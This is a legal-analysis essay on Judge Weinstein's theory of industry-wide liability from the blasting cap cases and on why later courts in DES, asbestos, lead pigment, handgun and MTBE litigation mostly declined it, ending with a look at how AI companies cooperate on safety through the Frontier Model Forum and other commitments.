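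Weinstein also anticipated the complaint that he was penalising companies for cooperating on safety. He wrote that joint liability should not be seen as "punishment" for setting up industry-wide institutions. Judges would only be doing what they had traditionally done, reviewing the decisions about risk and cost behind an industry's safety practices, "whether organized or unorganized".

This answer depends on treating organised and unorganised industries alike. If companies that separately follow a bad custom face the same liability as companies that agree on one through an association, then the association doesn't add to its members' liability. But this equal treatment rests on the independent-adherence route, the weakest part of Weinstein's theory. Even under his theory, organised companies are somewhat worse off, because they produce minutes, accident statistics and correspondence that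 a plaintiff can use as evidence.

### The burden shift

The final stage concerns proof of causation. Weinstein relied on section 433B(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the provision based on the quail hunters in *Summers v. Tice*. He held that the companies would have to disprove causation if the plaintiffs could establish three things by a preponderance of the evidence:

1. Some one of the named defendants made the cap that caused the injury.
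2. Each named defendant breached a duty of care to the plaintiff.
3. The breaches were similar in nature and happened at about the same time.

The companies objected that the caps might have come from Canada or from firms that had closed. Weinstein replied that the plaintiffs had to show that the cap more likely than not came from one of the defendants, but did not have to rule out every other source.

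The companies also pointed out that the hunters had fired moments before the injury, whereas a manufacturer might have sold a cap long before a child found it. In Weinstein's view, the law required the defendants' acts to be close in time to each other, not to the injury, so several companies selling unlabelled caps during the same years could meet the requirement. He cited a Quebec case about merchants who had sold cartridges to boys, in which the connection was more complicated than the one between the hunters and their companion.

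Sheiner thought Weinstein had relaxed the hunting rule too far. In *Summers*, one of the two defendants had certainly fired the shot, and that certainty made up for the doubt about which one. Under Weinstein's standard, plaintiffs could apparently sue companies that together held only slightly more than half of the market. Sheiner would have required "clear and convincing evidence" that one of the defendants was responsible, which she took to mean defendants with about 75 to 80 percent of the market together. Her standard seems preferable, since the argument for making careless companies clear themselves is weaker if there is a good chance that none of them made the item. Her standard would probably have made little difference in *Chance*, where the plaintiffs had sued substantially the whole industry.

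### Responsibility for the harm, or only a change in who must prove it

Weinstein's three conditions for shifting the burden of proof do not include joint control. Careless companies that had never cooperated could meet all three, just as the hunters in *Summers* were liable without having planned anything together. This raises the question of what joint control adds.

Joint control of a risk may make each company responsible for the harm. Weinstein wrote that where a group clearly controls a risk together, the issue of who caused the injury is "distinctly secondary". Or joint control may only help to justify shifting the burden of proof, so that a company can still escape liability by proving that the cap was not its own. Suppose that Atlas had jointly decided with the others not to label caps, but could show from its records that it had never sold any in Nevada. Atlas would have to pay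 the Nevada child under the first reading but not under the second.

Sheiner criticised Weinstein for combining the two ideas without analysing causation. She argued that if the companies had acted in concert, taking part in the plan was enough to make each of them a cause of the injury, so the plaintiffs had nothing more to prove and the burden did not need to shift. She is right that a burden shift has no purpose if every participant is already responsible. But plaintiffs would still need to prove that a company in the group made the cap, because if an outside company made it, the plan may have had nothing to do with the injury.

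The opinion probably makes the most sense if the result depends on whether the evidence shows that the companies acted together. Subsection (2) of section 433B makes defendants whose conduct combined to cause harm prove how to divide it, and Weinstein said that it would apply only if the companies had acted in concert or as a joint enterprise. Subsection (3), the hunters' rule, covers defendants who acted independently. On this reading, companies that agreed, openly or tacitly, to leave off warnings are responsible as a group, while each company that merely followed the same custom has to prove that it did not make the cap to avoid liability.

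Weinstein's treatment of the *Hall* families does not fit this reading very well. They too alleged that the industry had cooperated on labelling, and they knew who had made the caps. If agreement made every participant responsible, the Hall boys should have been able to keep Du Pont in their case against Hercules. But Weinstein removed Du Pont on the procedural ground that its presence would burden the court and the defendants without any appropriate benefit to the plaintiffs. He chose not to apply the stronger version of joint control, and he left undecided whether Du Pont would otherwise have been responsible for a Hercules cap.

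### Racing cases and manufacturers

The stronger version rests mainly on cases about racing and assault. One that Weinstein cited, *Hanrahan v. Cochran*, involved two men, Cochran and Knapp, who raced their horses side by side along a crowded street in Syracuse, New York. A collision with Knapp's sleigh killed a man named Hanrahan. The trial judge dismissed the claim against Cochran because his sleigh had not hit anyone. On appeal in 1896, Ward held that a jury should decide the matter, because the two men had acted in concert and a jury could find that the accident would not have happened "but for this race".

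The Supreme Court of Delaware applied the same principle to a road race. Two teenagers, Robert Race and Ronald Bierczynski, drove down a hill almost side by side at more than twice the speed limit of 25 miles per hour. Race lost control and hit another car. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the crash. *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (Herrmann, 1968) held that everyone in a road race is liable for the harm another racer does, because each has "induced and encouraged the tort".

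These cases support Weinstein on an important point, that joint responsibility for a dangerous activity does not depend on uncertainty about who caused the injury. The injured people knew exactly who had hit them, and the other racer was still liable. New York's highest court also applied the principle to employers in *De Carvalho v. Brunner* (1918), allowing a jury to hold them liable for their drivers' fast driving if it was "an act done in concert". Sheiner noted that judges had found concert in an assault by 75 to 80 men, so the group has no fixed size limit.

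Whether the analogy works for manufacturers depends on how they influenced one another. In a race, each person speeds up because the other does. An agreement not to label caps could work similarly. A company that might have added a warning to win customers or protect children would hold back because of its promise to the others. The agreement would then have contributed to the absence of a warning on every cap, whoever made it.

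But the plaintiffs would have to prove that influence. If Hercules would have left its caps unlabelled whatever Du Pont did, then Du Pont's agreement made no difference to a child injured by a Hercules cap. Sheiner pointed out a similar problem in racing cases with more than two drivers, since two of them might have raced even if the third had stayed at home. She preferred to ask whether each participant was a "substantial factor" in bringing the race about. That test would be easier to apply to a company that argued against labels in a committee meeting than to one that went along with the result.

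The racing cases give very little support for holding defendants liable for independently following a custom. Two drivers who happen to be speeding on the same road are not racing, even if everyone speeds there. Ward said that either concert "must appear" or the defendant's act must naturally have produced the other person's act. He also thought it irrelevant to the racers' negligence that other people often raced on the same street. A common practice neither excuses carelessness nor makes separate careless acts joint. For manufacturers who have not agreed on anything, *Summers* is a much better precedent, but it only shifts the burden of proof.

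Weinstein also relied on several business cases that only partly resemble *Chance*. In an 1898 case, the owner and the lessee of a building used to store explosive powder, along with the buyer of the powder, were all liable for an explosion there. In a 1960 case, an explosive charge injured a worker, and the judges treated the makers of the blasting cap and the dynamite together because either component could have set off the charge. Every defendant in these two cases had some connection to the object that exploded, whereas five of the six companies in *Chance* had never handled the cap that injured a given child. Sheiner called this a "horizontal" shift of liability, from one manufacturer to its competitors, and acknowledged that it was a new feature of the theory.

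### Sheiner's seven elements

Sheiner tried to turn Weinstein's reasoning into a more orderly rule, which she called enterprise liability. Sheiner's article became influential, and more than 100 cases have cited it, including *Sindell*. She proposed that a plaintiff should have to prove seven elements:

1. The plaintiff is not at fault for being unable to identify the maker, and the nature of the defendants' conduct is the reason that she cannot.
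2. All the defendants made a generically similar defective product.
3. The defect caused the plaintiff's injury.
4. The defendants owed a duty to the class of people to which the plaintiff belonged.
5. There is clear and convincing evidence that one of the defendants made the product that injured her.
6. The industry had an inadequate safety standard for making the product.
7. Each defendant committed a tort, whether the claim is for negligence, breach of warranty or strict liability.

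The requirements of duty, defect and wrongdoing by each defendant closely follow Weinstein. Sheiner added the requirement that the plaintiff be blameless, which Weinstein had not made a separate element, and raised the standard of proof for showing that the maker was among the defendants.

Sheiner's sixth element is that the companies independently adhered to a common standard. She took it from Weinstein and made it the centre of her theory. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the companies agreed with each other. Sheiner admitted that a common standard alone was too weak to make every company a cause of the injury, but she thought it was enough to shift the burden of proof when combined with a high probability that one of the defendants was responsible. Her theory resolves the ambiguity about joint control in favour of shifting the burden, since a company can escape liability by proving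 that its product could not have caused the injury.

Sheiner set a strict standard for such proof. A company with 2 percent of the market could not clear itself by showing that a rival had 75 percent. But if the plaintiff's mother had taken red pills in Milwaukee in 1955, a company could leave the case by proving that it had sold only pills of another colour, or that it had sold no pills in Milwaukee that year.

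Most significantly, she dropped Weinstein's limit to small industries. Hundreds of companies had made DES, and some plaintiffs had sued as many as 94 of them. She also did not separately require joint awareness, joint capacity or a trade association. To make the result fairer to small companies, she proposed dividing the damages by market share, which Weinstein had not suggested. But she also described the liability as joint and several, so a plaintiff could apparently collect all the damages from one company, which would then have to recover the other companies' shares from them. She cited an estimate that Eli Lilly and five or six other manufacturers had about 90 percent of the DES market, so a plaintiff could meet her standard of proof by suing only a few large firms.

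### The Pennsylvania court's three elements

The Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Burnside v. Abbott Labs* (1985) gave a much shorter and narrower list. The judges refused to apply the theory to DES, and they described it as having three elements:

1. One of a small number of defendants in an industry made the product that caused the injury.
2. The defendants had joint knowledge of the product's risks and a joint capacity to reduce them.
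3. Each defendant failed to take steps to reduce the risk and instead delegated this responsibility to a trade association.

The first element turns Weinstein's caution about large industries into a fixed condition, which is stricter than his wording but consistent with his concern. The second is close to what he required under his enterprise argument. The Pennsylvania Superior Court also objected that the plaintiffs had not sued substantially the whole DES industry. The children in *Chance* had sued nearly all the blasting cap makers, but to shift the burden, Weinstein required only that the cap more probably than not came from one of the defendants.

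The list omits the requirement that the companies' breaches be similar and close in time, and the rule that a plaintiff can prove joint control through agreement or parallel conduct. The Pennsylvania judges also wrote that *Hall* involved "evidence" of a common standard and of delegation to the association, but in 1972 these were only allegations.

The delegation requirement is the largest departure from Hall. Weinstein wrote that the manufacturers had in effect delegated some safety functions to the IME, but only as one of the plaintiffs' allegations, not as a condition of liability. The Pennsylvania version nevertheless spread. In 2004 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit listed almost the same three elements, including the defendants' choice to delegate responsibility to a trade association, in a case against Baxter Healthcare and other companies.

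The Pennsylvania test has a strange result because it requires companies to have delegated responsibility for safety to a trade association. If six manufacturers with no association signed a written agreement never to put warnings on their products, the agreement would fail the test, although Weinstein would see it as the clearest kind of joint control. The same companies could become liable if they set up an association and gave it responsibility for safety. Weinstein answered the charge of punishing cooperation by saying that organised and unorganised practices would receive the same scrutiny, but that answer fails under a test that only an organised industry can meet.

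## Why most later courts declined to follow the ruling

After 1972, plaintiffs tried to use Weinstein's theory against the makers of DES, asbestos products and lead pigment, and they nearly always lost. The judges' reasons differed in ways that matter to anyone who wants to use the theory again. Some thought the companies before them had not behaved enough like the blasting cap makers, so a plaintiff with better facts might still succeed. Others would not adopt the theory on any facts, or thought somebody else should decide whether to adopt it.

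### How California chose market share liability

Judith Sindell's mother took DES while pregnant with her. Sindell later had a malignant bladder tumour removed and needed constant monitoring for further cancer. She sued eleven drug companies for $1 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The trial judge dismissed her case because she could not say which company had made the pills.

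When the case reached the Supreme Court of California in 1980, one of her arguments came from *Hall*. She alleged that the companies had collaborated in testing and promoting DES and had jointly set and followed industry-wide standards on testing and warnings. These allegations closely resemble those of the children in *Chance*, but the judges refused to apply the theory.

The judges in Sindell's case pointed out that at least 200 companies had made DES, and that Weinstein had cautioned against applying his reasoning to large industries. They also read *Hall* as basing joint control on the allegation that the companies had delegated some safety functions to a trade association, and Sindell had alleged nothing similar. The DES makers all used the same formula, but the judges did not see this as evidence of a common plan, because the formula was a scientific constant. Federal law also required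 manufacturers to follow the version in the United States Pharmacopeia, an official compendium of drugs.

The judges considered regulation equally important. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controlled how companies tested, made and marketed drugs, including their warning labels, so the government had suggested or compelled much of the industry's standard. The judges thought it unfair to make a company pay for injuries from a drug it had not supplied "simply because it followed the standards of the industry". A company that followed those standards could still be liable for injuries from its own drug.

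This is a serious objection to Weinstein's theory, because companies do not jointly control a risk if a regulator tells each of them how to deal with it. But the objection does not fit Sindell's allegations very well. She alleged that the FDA allowed companies to sell DES for preventing miscarriages only as an experimental drug, with a label saying so, and that they sold it without limit and without warning of the danger. If that was true, the companies themselves chose to leave the warning off.

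The judges also doubted that concert of action could rest on a tacit understanding not to do something. This doubt would have been a problem for the children in *Chance*, whose main complaint was that the companies had agreed not to label their caps. It seems misplaced, at least for competitors, because their agreement to leave off a safety feature removes the pressure to add it.

The judges rejected the existing theories but did not want Sindell to lose. They thought negligent companies, rather than an innocent plaintiff, should bear the cost of the injury, and that the companies could insure against it and spread the cost among their customers. The companies had also contributed to the lack of evidence by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear.

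The main obstacle was that Sindell had not sued everyone who might have made the pills. Only five of the 200 companies were involved in the appeal, which gave little assurance that the right one was in court. The judges solved this by counting sales instead of companies. If Sindell sued the few large companies that she said had made 90 percent of the DES, and proved their share, there would be only a 10 percent chance that the actual maker was not among them. The judges required her to sue the makers of a "substantial" share, without saying how much that was, and declined to adopt Sheiner's figure of 75 to 80 percent.

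Market share liability also addressed the drug companies' objection to paying for harm caused by one another's products, which industry-wide liability could not do. Once this milder remedy was available, DES plaintiffs had less need for industry-wide liability, and judges who sympathised with them had less reason to adopt it.

States were divided even over market share liability, the milder remedy. By 1993 the highest courts of six states had adopted some version of it and those of four had rejected it, according to *City of Philadelphia and Philadelphia Housing Authority v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (1993), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania.

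### Too many makers, or too few of them in court

When hundreds of companies make a product, they are less likely to have controlled its risk jointly, and a plaintiff will find it harder to bring all of them to court. Both difficulties arose in the Supreme Court of Washington's *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984). Shirley Martin took DES from May 1962 until the birth of her daughter Rita that October. Rita was diagnosed with cancer in January 1980, when she was 17. Shirley, her doctor and the pharmacist could not remember which company had made the pills. As many as 300 companies may have sold DES between 1947 and 1971, entering and leaving the market throughout that time, and many had apparently lost their records or never kept any.

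The judges noted that no court in a DES case had yet accepted industry-wide liability, and they rejected it too. They also rejected California's version of market share liability, because *Sindell* left unclear who would pay the share of the companies not in court. Suppose a plaintiff's damages are $100,000, the companies she sues have 60 percent of the market, and one of them has 20 percent. That company would owe $20,000 if it paid only for its share of the whole market, but $33,333 if the companies in court had to cover all the damages. The judges devised their own version, under which Martin could sue a single company.

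A plaintiff can also fail to sue enough companies when the industry is small. Feikens, a federal judge in Michigan, heard such a case in *Marshall v. Celotex* (1987). Frederick Marshall had insulated pipes and fitted ships at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay from 1967 to 1971, and he died in 1981 of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The insulation had arrived in bulk in plain wrapping. The Navy kept no records of who supplied the base, but its lists of approved products named eight possible suppliers, and Marshall's widow sued six of them.

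She argued that she had sued six of seven possible makers and therefore about 85 percent of the market. Feikens replied that market share had to be measured by sales, not by the number of companies. Nobody knew how much each company had sold, and the two missing companies, Owens-Corning and Johns-Manville, might have supplied most of the insulation. Alternative liability failed for a similar reason, because she could not show that one of the six had harmed her husband.

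Weinstein's test was more lenient, but without sales figures Marshall's widow could not even have shown that the insulation more likely than not came from one of the defendants. Even in a small industry, then, a plaintiff needs evidence of how much each company sold and where.

### Products that are not equally dangerous

Feikens refused to apply market share liability partly because asbestos products differ in the type and amount of fibre and in their physical form, and some are much more dangerous than others. A company that sold half the insulation might have caused much less than half the harm, so it would be unfair to make it pay for half.

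Judges have given the same reason in cases about lead pigment, silicone breast implants and perfumes. They have sometimes disagreed about similar products. Hawaii's highest court accepted market share liability for a blood product used by haemophiliacs, while a federal judge in Idaho rejected it for a blood-clotting agent.

These rulings have less bearing on industry-wide liability than they appear to, because Weinstein did not use sales to estimate the harm each company had done. If six companies agree to leave warnings off their blasting caps, the agreement affects every cap, including those that are harder to set off.

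Differences between products could still matter under Weinstein's theory, because the companies' breaches have to be similar and a company whose product was much safer might not have breached its duty at all. But a plaintiff who cannot use market share liability because the products vary has more reason to try his theory, if she can prove joint control.

### No joint decision about the feature that caused the harm

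Few later plaintiffs could prove the cooperation that *Hall* required. The Washington judges thought that *Hall* called for "industry-wide cooperation of a much greater degree" than Martin had alleged. Yet the DES companies had cooperated more than a reader of *Sindell* might guess.

In December 1940 the FDA called a meeting of companies that had applied to sell DES. It did not think any of them had enough clinical data to show that the drug was safe and effective, so it asked them to combine their data in a "master file". It also asked them to use the same chemical standard and agree on uniform labelling for uses and doses. A small committee of company representatives compiled the data. In late 1941 the FDA approved DES, and the committee disbanded.

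The competitors' committee, which gathered safety data, and their common labels were weaker evidence of joint control than they might seem, because the approval covered conditions such as menopausal symptoms but not problems in pregnancy. Companies did not begin applying to sell DES for preventing miscarriages until 1947, and they relied mostly on studies by independent researchers. The Supreme Court of Washington reported that the trial judge in a New Jersey case refused to treat the 1940 applications as evidence of concerted wrongdoing because they had nothing to do with pregnancy.

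This approach is stricter than Weinstein's in 1974, when he considered the explosives committee's 1927 recommendation. That recommendation concerned the missing warning, although it was made long before the accidents. The DES committee's work was closer in time but concerned different uses of the drug. The subject of the cooperation therefore seems to matter more than its date, and general evidence that an industry worked together on safety may not be enough.

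The FDA's role would also have weakened the plaintiffs' case. The companies had pooled their data because the agency asked them to, and it is harder to blame an industry for cooperation that the government organised.

The widow in *Marshall* did not allege joint control. She had sued companies that sold the same type of product, without claiming that they had set its safety standard together. Feikens quoted a 1986 ruling in another asbestos case, *Vigiolto v. Johns-Manville*, in which a federal judge in Pennsylvania thought the theory could apply if a small number of manufacturers knowingly controlled the uniform practices of their industry or delegated safety functions to a trade association.

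Because it uses the word "or", the *Vigiolto* version does not require a trade association, unlike the test in *Burnside*. This makes it much closer to Weinstein's reasoning.

Feikens also disagreed with many other judges about how the theory works. He thought that Weinstein had used joint control to make the companies jointly liable, and had relied on alternative liability, or an early form of market share liability, to shift the burden of proof. On that reading, Marshall's widow would have needed a separate way to overcome the problem of causation, even if she proved joint control. Feikens accepted that some courts had assumed otherwise. The 1972 opinion can support either reading, so a court that wanted to adopt the theory would have to choose between them.

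### Lead pigment and the question of who can change the law

Lead pigment makers had an active trade association, which at first makes their industry seem like the best chance for the theory after blasting caps. The City of Philadelphia and its housing authority sued five manufacturers and the Lead Industries Association for more than $100 million, mostly to pay for finding and removing lead paint in the city's housing. The city and the housing authority could not tell which manufacturer's pigment was on which wall.

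The appeal judges had to assume the allegations were true, because the companies had asked for dismissal before trial. According to the plaintiffs, the manufacturers had known since the early 1900s that lead paint was very dangerous and that safer pigments such as zinc oxide were available. Some of the manufacturers founded the association in 1928. It collected research on lead poisoning, tried to discredit studies that showed the danger, and paid for research to refute them. It also advertised lead paint as safe and lobbied legislators who were considering restrictions.

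In some ways this was worse than anything the children in *Chance* had alleged. The explosives association had at least run a programme to warn people about blasting caps. But the Third Circuit rejected the claim without deciding whether the companies had jointly controlled the risk. The housing authority could not use industry-wide liability because Pennsylvania had not adopted it. (The city's main claims were also too late.)

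A federal court that hears a claim under state law must apply that state's law, and if the state's highest court has not ruled on a question, the federal court must predict how it would rule. The Third Circuit wanted an "authoritative signal" that the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania would accept industry-wide liability, but the Pennsylvania Superior Court had refused to adopt the theory in *Cummins v. Firestone* (1985), a case about an exploding tyre assembly. The Superior Court observed that virtually every jurisdiction had rejected the theory and said only the state's supreme court or legislature should make such a drastic change. The Third Circuit reasoned that a change too drastic for a state appeals court was also too drastic for a federal court.

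A good argument for this restraint is that a federal judge who guesses wrong about state law can make companies pay large sums under a rule the state never accepts. The plaintiffs had also chosen to sue in federal court, as the Third Circuit pointed out, and so gave up the chance to persuade Pennsylvania's own judges.

Under this standard, courts can keep rejecting a theory because other courts have rejected it, without anyone examining it properly. The standard would also have prevented Weinstein from allowing the joint claims in 1972, since he did not ask what each of the ten states had accepted.

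The Third Circuit's ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether a strong trade association is enough for joint control. If a court had considered the facts, the plaintiffs would probably have had some difficulty showing that the companies breached their duties at about the same time, because the companies had belonged to the association at different times and the period in question ran from the early 1900s to 1977. Much of the association's alleged work was also in defending and promoting lead paint, which might prove fraud or conspiracy but is not quite the same as jointly deciding on a safety feature. The plaintiffs had argued concert of action and conspiracy in the trial court but dropped both on appeal.

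Four years later, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1997) decided its own lead pigment case, *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association*, and refused to apply market share liability. Some public bodies have since turned to public nuisance, a claim that someone has interfered with rights the public shares. In a case that Ceisler (2023) considered on appeal, a Pennsylvania county sued five companies and asked the court to declare lead paint a public nuisance.

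### Weinstein's gun case

Weinstein later heard another case against an industry whose victims could not identify the manufacturer. In January 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in his court. They argued that the companies distributed guns so carelessly that many ended up in an illegal market that supplied criminals and minors. Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, joined the case later. Nobody ever found the gun, and Kelly (2000), in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, explained that Fox could not link his injuries to any particular maker of .25 calibre handguns.

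Seven plaintiffs went to trial against 25 of the companies. The jury found 15 of them negligent but awarded damages against only three, for the injuries to Fox and his mother. The damages totaled $4 million, but Weinstein had allowed the case to proceed on market share liability, so each company owed only a percentage of that equal to its share of the national handgun market. American Arms owed $9,000, Beretta $241,000 and Taurus $272,000, or about 13 percent of the damages together. Under joint and several liability, Fox and his mother could have collected the full $4 million from any of the three.

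In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (E.D.N.Y. 1999), Weinstein upheld the verdict. He reasoned that manufacturers have a duty to protect the people their products might hurt because they have a special ability to detect and reduce the risks. He had similarly argued in 1972 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to take precautions.

The companies appealed, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether they owed such a duty and whether market share liability could apply. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the Court of Appeals answered no to both. The judges held that being able to foresee or reduce a harm was not enough to create a duty. They worried about liability to thousands of possible plaintiffs for crimes that happened after a gun had passed through a distributor, a shop and often several owners. They also found no evidence that different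 marketing would have prevented the shootings.

On market share liability, the judges emphasised that guns are not interchangeable and that the manufacturer can often be identified. More importantly, the companies had marketed their guns in different ways, and some might have contributed much more than others to the illegal market, so a company's share of handgun sales did not measure the risk from its own marketing. New York had accepted market share liability for DES because the makers had acted in parallel to sell an identical product.

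The judges did not discuss *Hall*, and some of their reasons do not apply to it. They distinguished guns from hazardous products that lacked a safety feature or an adequate warning, for which a manufacturer can have a duty of care. An unlabelled blasting cap is one of those products. The plaintiffs also never claimed that the gun makers had uniform marketing practices, whereas the claim in *Chance* was based on a uniform practice.

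The blasting cap children would have more trouble with the judges' statement that being unable to find the evidence does not by itself justify market share liability. The judges cited an earlier case in which a plaintiff had to identify the maker of a truck tyre rim even though someone had lost the rim. A blasting cap that destroys its own markings is not very different from a lost rim, so joint control would have to be the extra reason for treating the children more favourably.

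### Rulings that left some room

Weinstein's theory had some influence in DES cases under another name. According to the Supreme Court of Washington, New York's highest court compared concert of action with the "joint control of risk" in *Hall* when it decided *Bichler v. Eli Lilly* (1982). The New York court thought a plaintiff could prove such control by showing an explicit agreement, or parallel behaviour that implied a tacit one. But New York did not adopt this approach for DES cases generally, and in 1989 it chose market share liability instead.

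The Supreme Court of Michigan went further in *Abel v. Eli Lilly* (1984), letting DES plaintiffs proceed on both concert of action and alternative liability. The plaintiffs said they had sued all the known makers, which probably made the judges more willing to shift the burden of proof. But the judges declined to consider industry-wide liability, which Michigan had not recognised. *Abel* therefore gives a plaintiff something close to Weinstein's result without endorsing his theory.

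The litigation over MTBE, a petrol additive that contaminated groundwater, produced a more inventive ruling. Water suppliers sued more than 200 companies and said they could not tell whose petrol had leaked into their wells. The companies argued that none of the fifteen states concerned recognised any form of collective liability. On 21 April 2005, Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal court in Manhattan let some 80 lawsuits go ahead, as JURIST's *Ruling on MTBE lawsuits against oil companies* (2005) reported.

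Scheindlin's *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Products Liability Litigation* (2005) described *Hall* sympathetically but repeated the warning that applying it to an industry with many producers might be unreasonable. Unlike Feikens, she treated joint awareness and joint capacity as reasons for relaxing the proof of causation. She thought MTBE was as good a case for market share liability as DES, and proposed a new version of that liability, the "commingled product" theory.

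She gave the example of ten refiners that each supply a tenth of the petrol in an underground tank. If a fifth of the petrol leaks, asking which two refiners' petrol got out would make no sense, because the petrol has mixed and the leak contains some from each refiner. Each refiner should therefore pay a share of the damage, unless it can prove that its petrol was not there. The plaintiff does not have to sue the whole market, but must make some effort to find out whose petrol was in the tank.

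This theory avoids the main objection to industry-wide liability because every company that pays has contributed to the harm. It would not have helped the children in *Chance*, because blasting caps from different manufacturers do not mix together.

Scheindlin was also more willing than the Third Circuit to predict that a state would accept a new form of liability, though both courts applied the same rule about predicting state law. Connecticut's supreme court had not ruled on collective liability, but it had approved a decision in favour of the families of three men who suffocated in a vault under a fuel depot. The companies in that case had supplied only about a quarter of the fuel in the tanks. She read the decision as a sign that Connecticut would combine market share liability with liability for harm that several companies cause together.

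Scheindlin relied partly on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's more recent summary of the law. The passages she quoted concern market share liability rather than joint control. One lists six factors that courts have considered in deciding whether to adopt it:

- whether the product is generic
- whether the harm takes a long time to appear
- whether the plaintiff cannot find out who made the product even after a thorough search for evidence
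- how clearly the defective product caused the harm
- whether other medical or environmental factors could have contributed to the harm
- whether there are good enough sales figures to divide the damages

Blasting caps fit this list fairly well, except that the harm is immediate. A draft of the Restatement that Scheindlin also quoted suggested that market share liability had an "exceedingly limited reach", because only products with a long interval between exposure and illness were likely to create the systematic problem of proof it is meant to address. Scheindlin gave more weight to whether the products were interchangeable than to delay, since MTBE spreads quickly and does its damage without much delay. Blasting caps also show that evidence can disappear for reasons other than the passage of time.

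### Refusals on the facts and refusals of the theory

The table shows how little these cases resembled the one that Weinstein considered in 1972.

| Ruling | Makers | Trade association | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, *Hall* and *Chance*, 1972 | Six companies sued, nearly the whole US industry | Allegedly central to the decision not to label | Joint claims in *Chance* allowed to continue |
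| Supreme Court of California, *Sindell*, 1980 | At least 200 | No delegation alleged | Refused on the facts; market share liability adopted |
| Supreme Court of Washington, *Martin*, 1984 | Perhaps 200 to 300 | None; temporary committee in 1940–41 | Refused on the facts and in principle |
| Feikens, *Marshall*, 1987 | Eight possible, six sued | No delegation alleged | Refused mainly on the facts |
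| Third Circuit, *City of Philadelphia*, 1993 | Five sued | Allegedly disputed research and fought regulation | Refused because Pennsylvania had not adopted the theory |
| Court of Appeals of the State of New York, *Hamilton*, 2001 | 49 sued, 25 tried | No part in the reasoning | *Hall* not discussed; duty and market share liability refused |
| Scheindlin, MTBE, 2005 | More than 200 | Not needed for her new theory | Lawsuits allowed to continue; market share liability favoured |

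*Sindell* and *Marshall* leave the most room for another plaintiff to try the theory. The California court in *Sindell* declined to apply it "in the present case", and Feikens noted in *Marshall* that the plaintiff had not alleged its main requirement. The Third Circuit refused the theory on any facts, but only because it thought Pennsylvania's own institutions should decide whether to adopt it. A different court might therefore have ruled differently, but better evidence would not have changed the Third Circuit's decision.

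*Martin* contains the most direct rejection. The Washington judges said the decisions against the theory all rested on the idea that tort law does not allow courts to hold an entire industry strictly liable for an injury from a defective product. This misdescribes Weinstein's theory, which required proof that each company had breached a duty. The judges had introduced the theory with a quotation about making activities bear the losses they cause. That is enterprise liability in the broad sense, and the quotation may have made the theory look more sweeping than it was. They also cited the lack of cooperation among DES makers, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected the theory in a case with stronger evidence of cooperation.

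Some objections to the theory do not depend on the facts of a particular case. Feikens mentioned that courts had objected to market share liability for asbestos because it would make every manufacturer an insurer of its competitors' products, and because wider liability could make it harder to spread losses through insurance. The Third Circuit added the cost of defending so many lawsuits and the possibility that companies would do less research. These objections are stronger against industry-wide liability, because a single company might have to pay for the whole injury.

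The best reply is that Weinstein's theory covers fewer companies than market-share liability does. A DES maker could be liable for its market share even if it had no influence over the other makers. A company that helped decide what safety features its whole industry would use had some influence over its rivals' products, so it is less unfair to hold it liable for them. But this reply works only if the plaintiff proves that the companies made a joint decision and didn't just follow a common custom.

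*Chance* was the only case in the table that involved a small industry, named nearly every manufacturer as a defendant, and included specific allegations that the manufacturers had made a joint decision about the missing safety feature. No jury heard the claims in that case together.

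## What AI companies decide together about safety

In 1972 Weinstein wanted to know who belonged to the explosives makers' association, how it made decisions, what it did with accident figures and whether it lobbied. The AI industry has no single equivalent. Its companies cooperate on safety through a small trade association, several sets of public promises and a few arrangements between individual firms, with different participants in each. Some of this cooperation consists of agreements that companies have signed or announced together. Some is shared practice, where companies behave alike without any known promise to do so. Some of what looks like industry policy is a separate choice by each company.

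### Who belongs

The nearest equivalent of the IME is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues, according to its *Our mission*.

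To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also requires it to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. The company must take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. All members have therefore accepted some basic safety practices, but each decides what its own guidelines contain.

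Several important developers are not members of the Forum, including the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. No Chinese developer is a member. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are members, have all released open-weight models, but other major publishers of such models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not members.

Two other arrangements have different participants. Sixteen companies made the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in May 2024. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

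| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Original Seoul signatory | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI / SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu (China) | No | Yes | No |
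| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in every column, so anyone who says "the industry" decided something about AI safety has to explain which companies they mean.

### What the Forum can decide

The Forum has three official aims: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and others share information. It concentrates on large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and much less on ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient bad medical advice.

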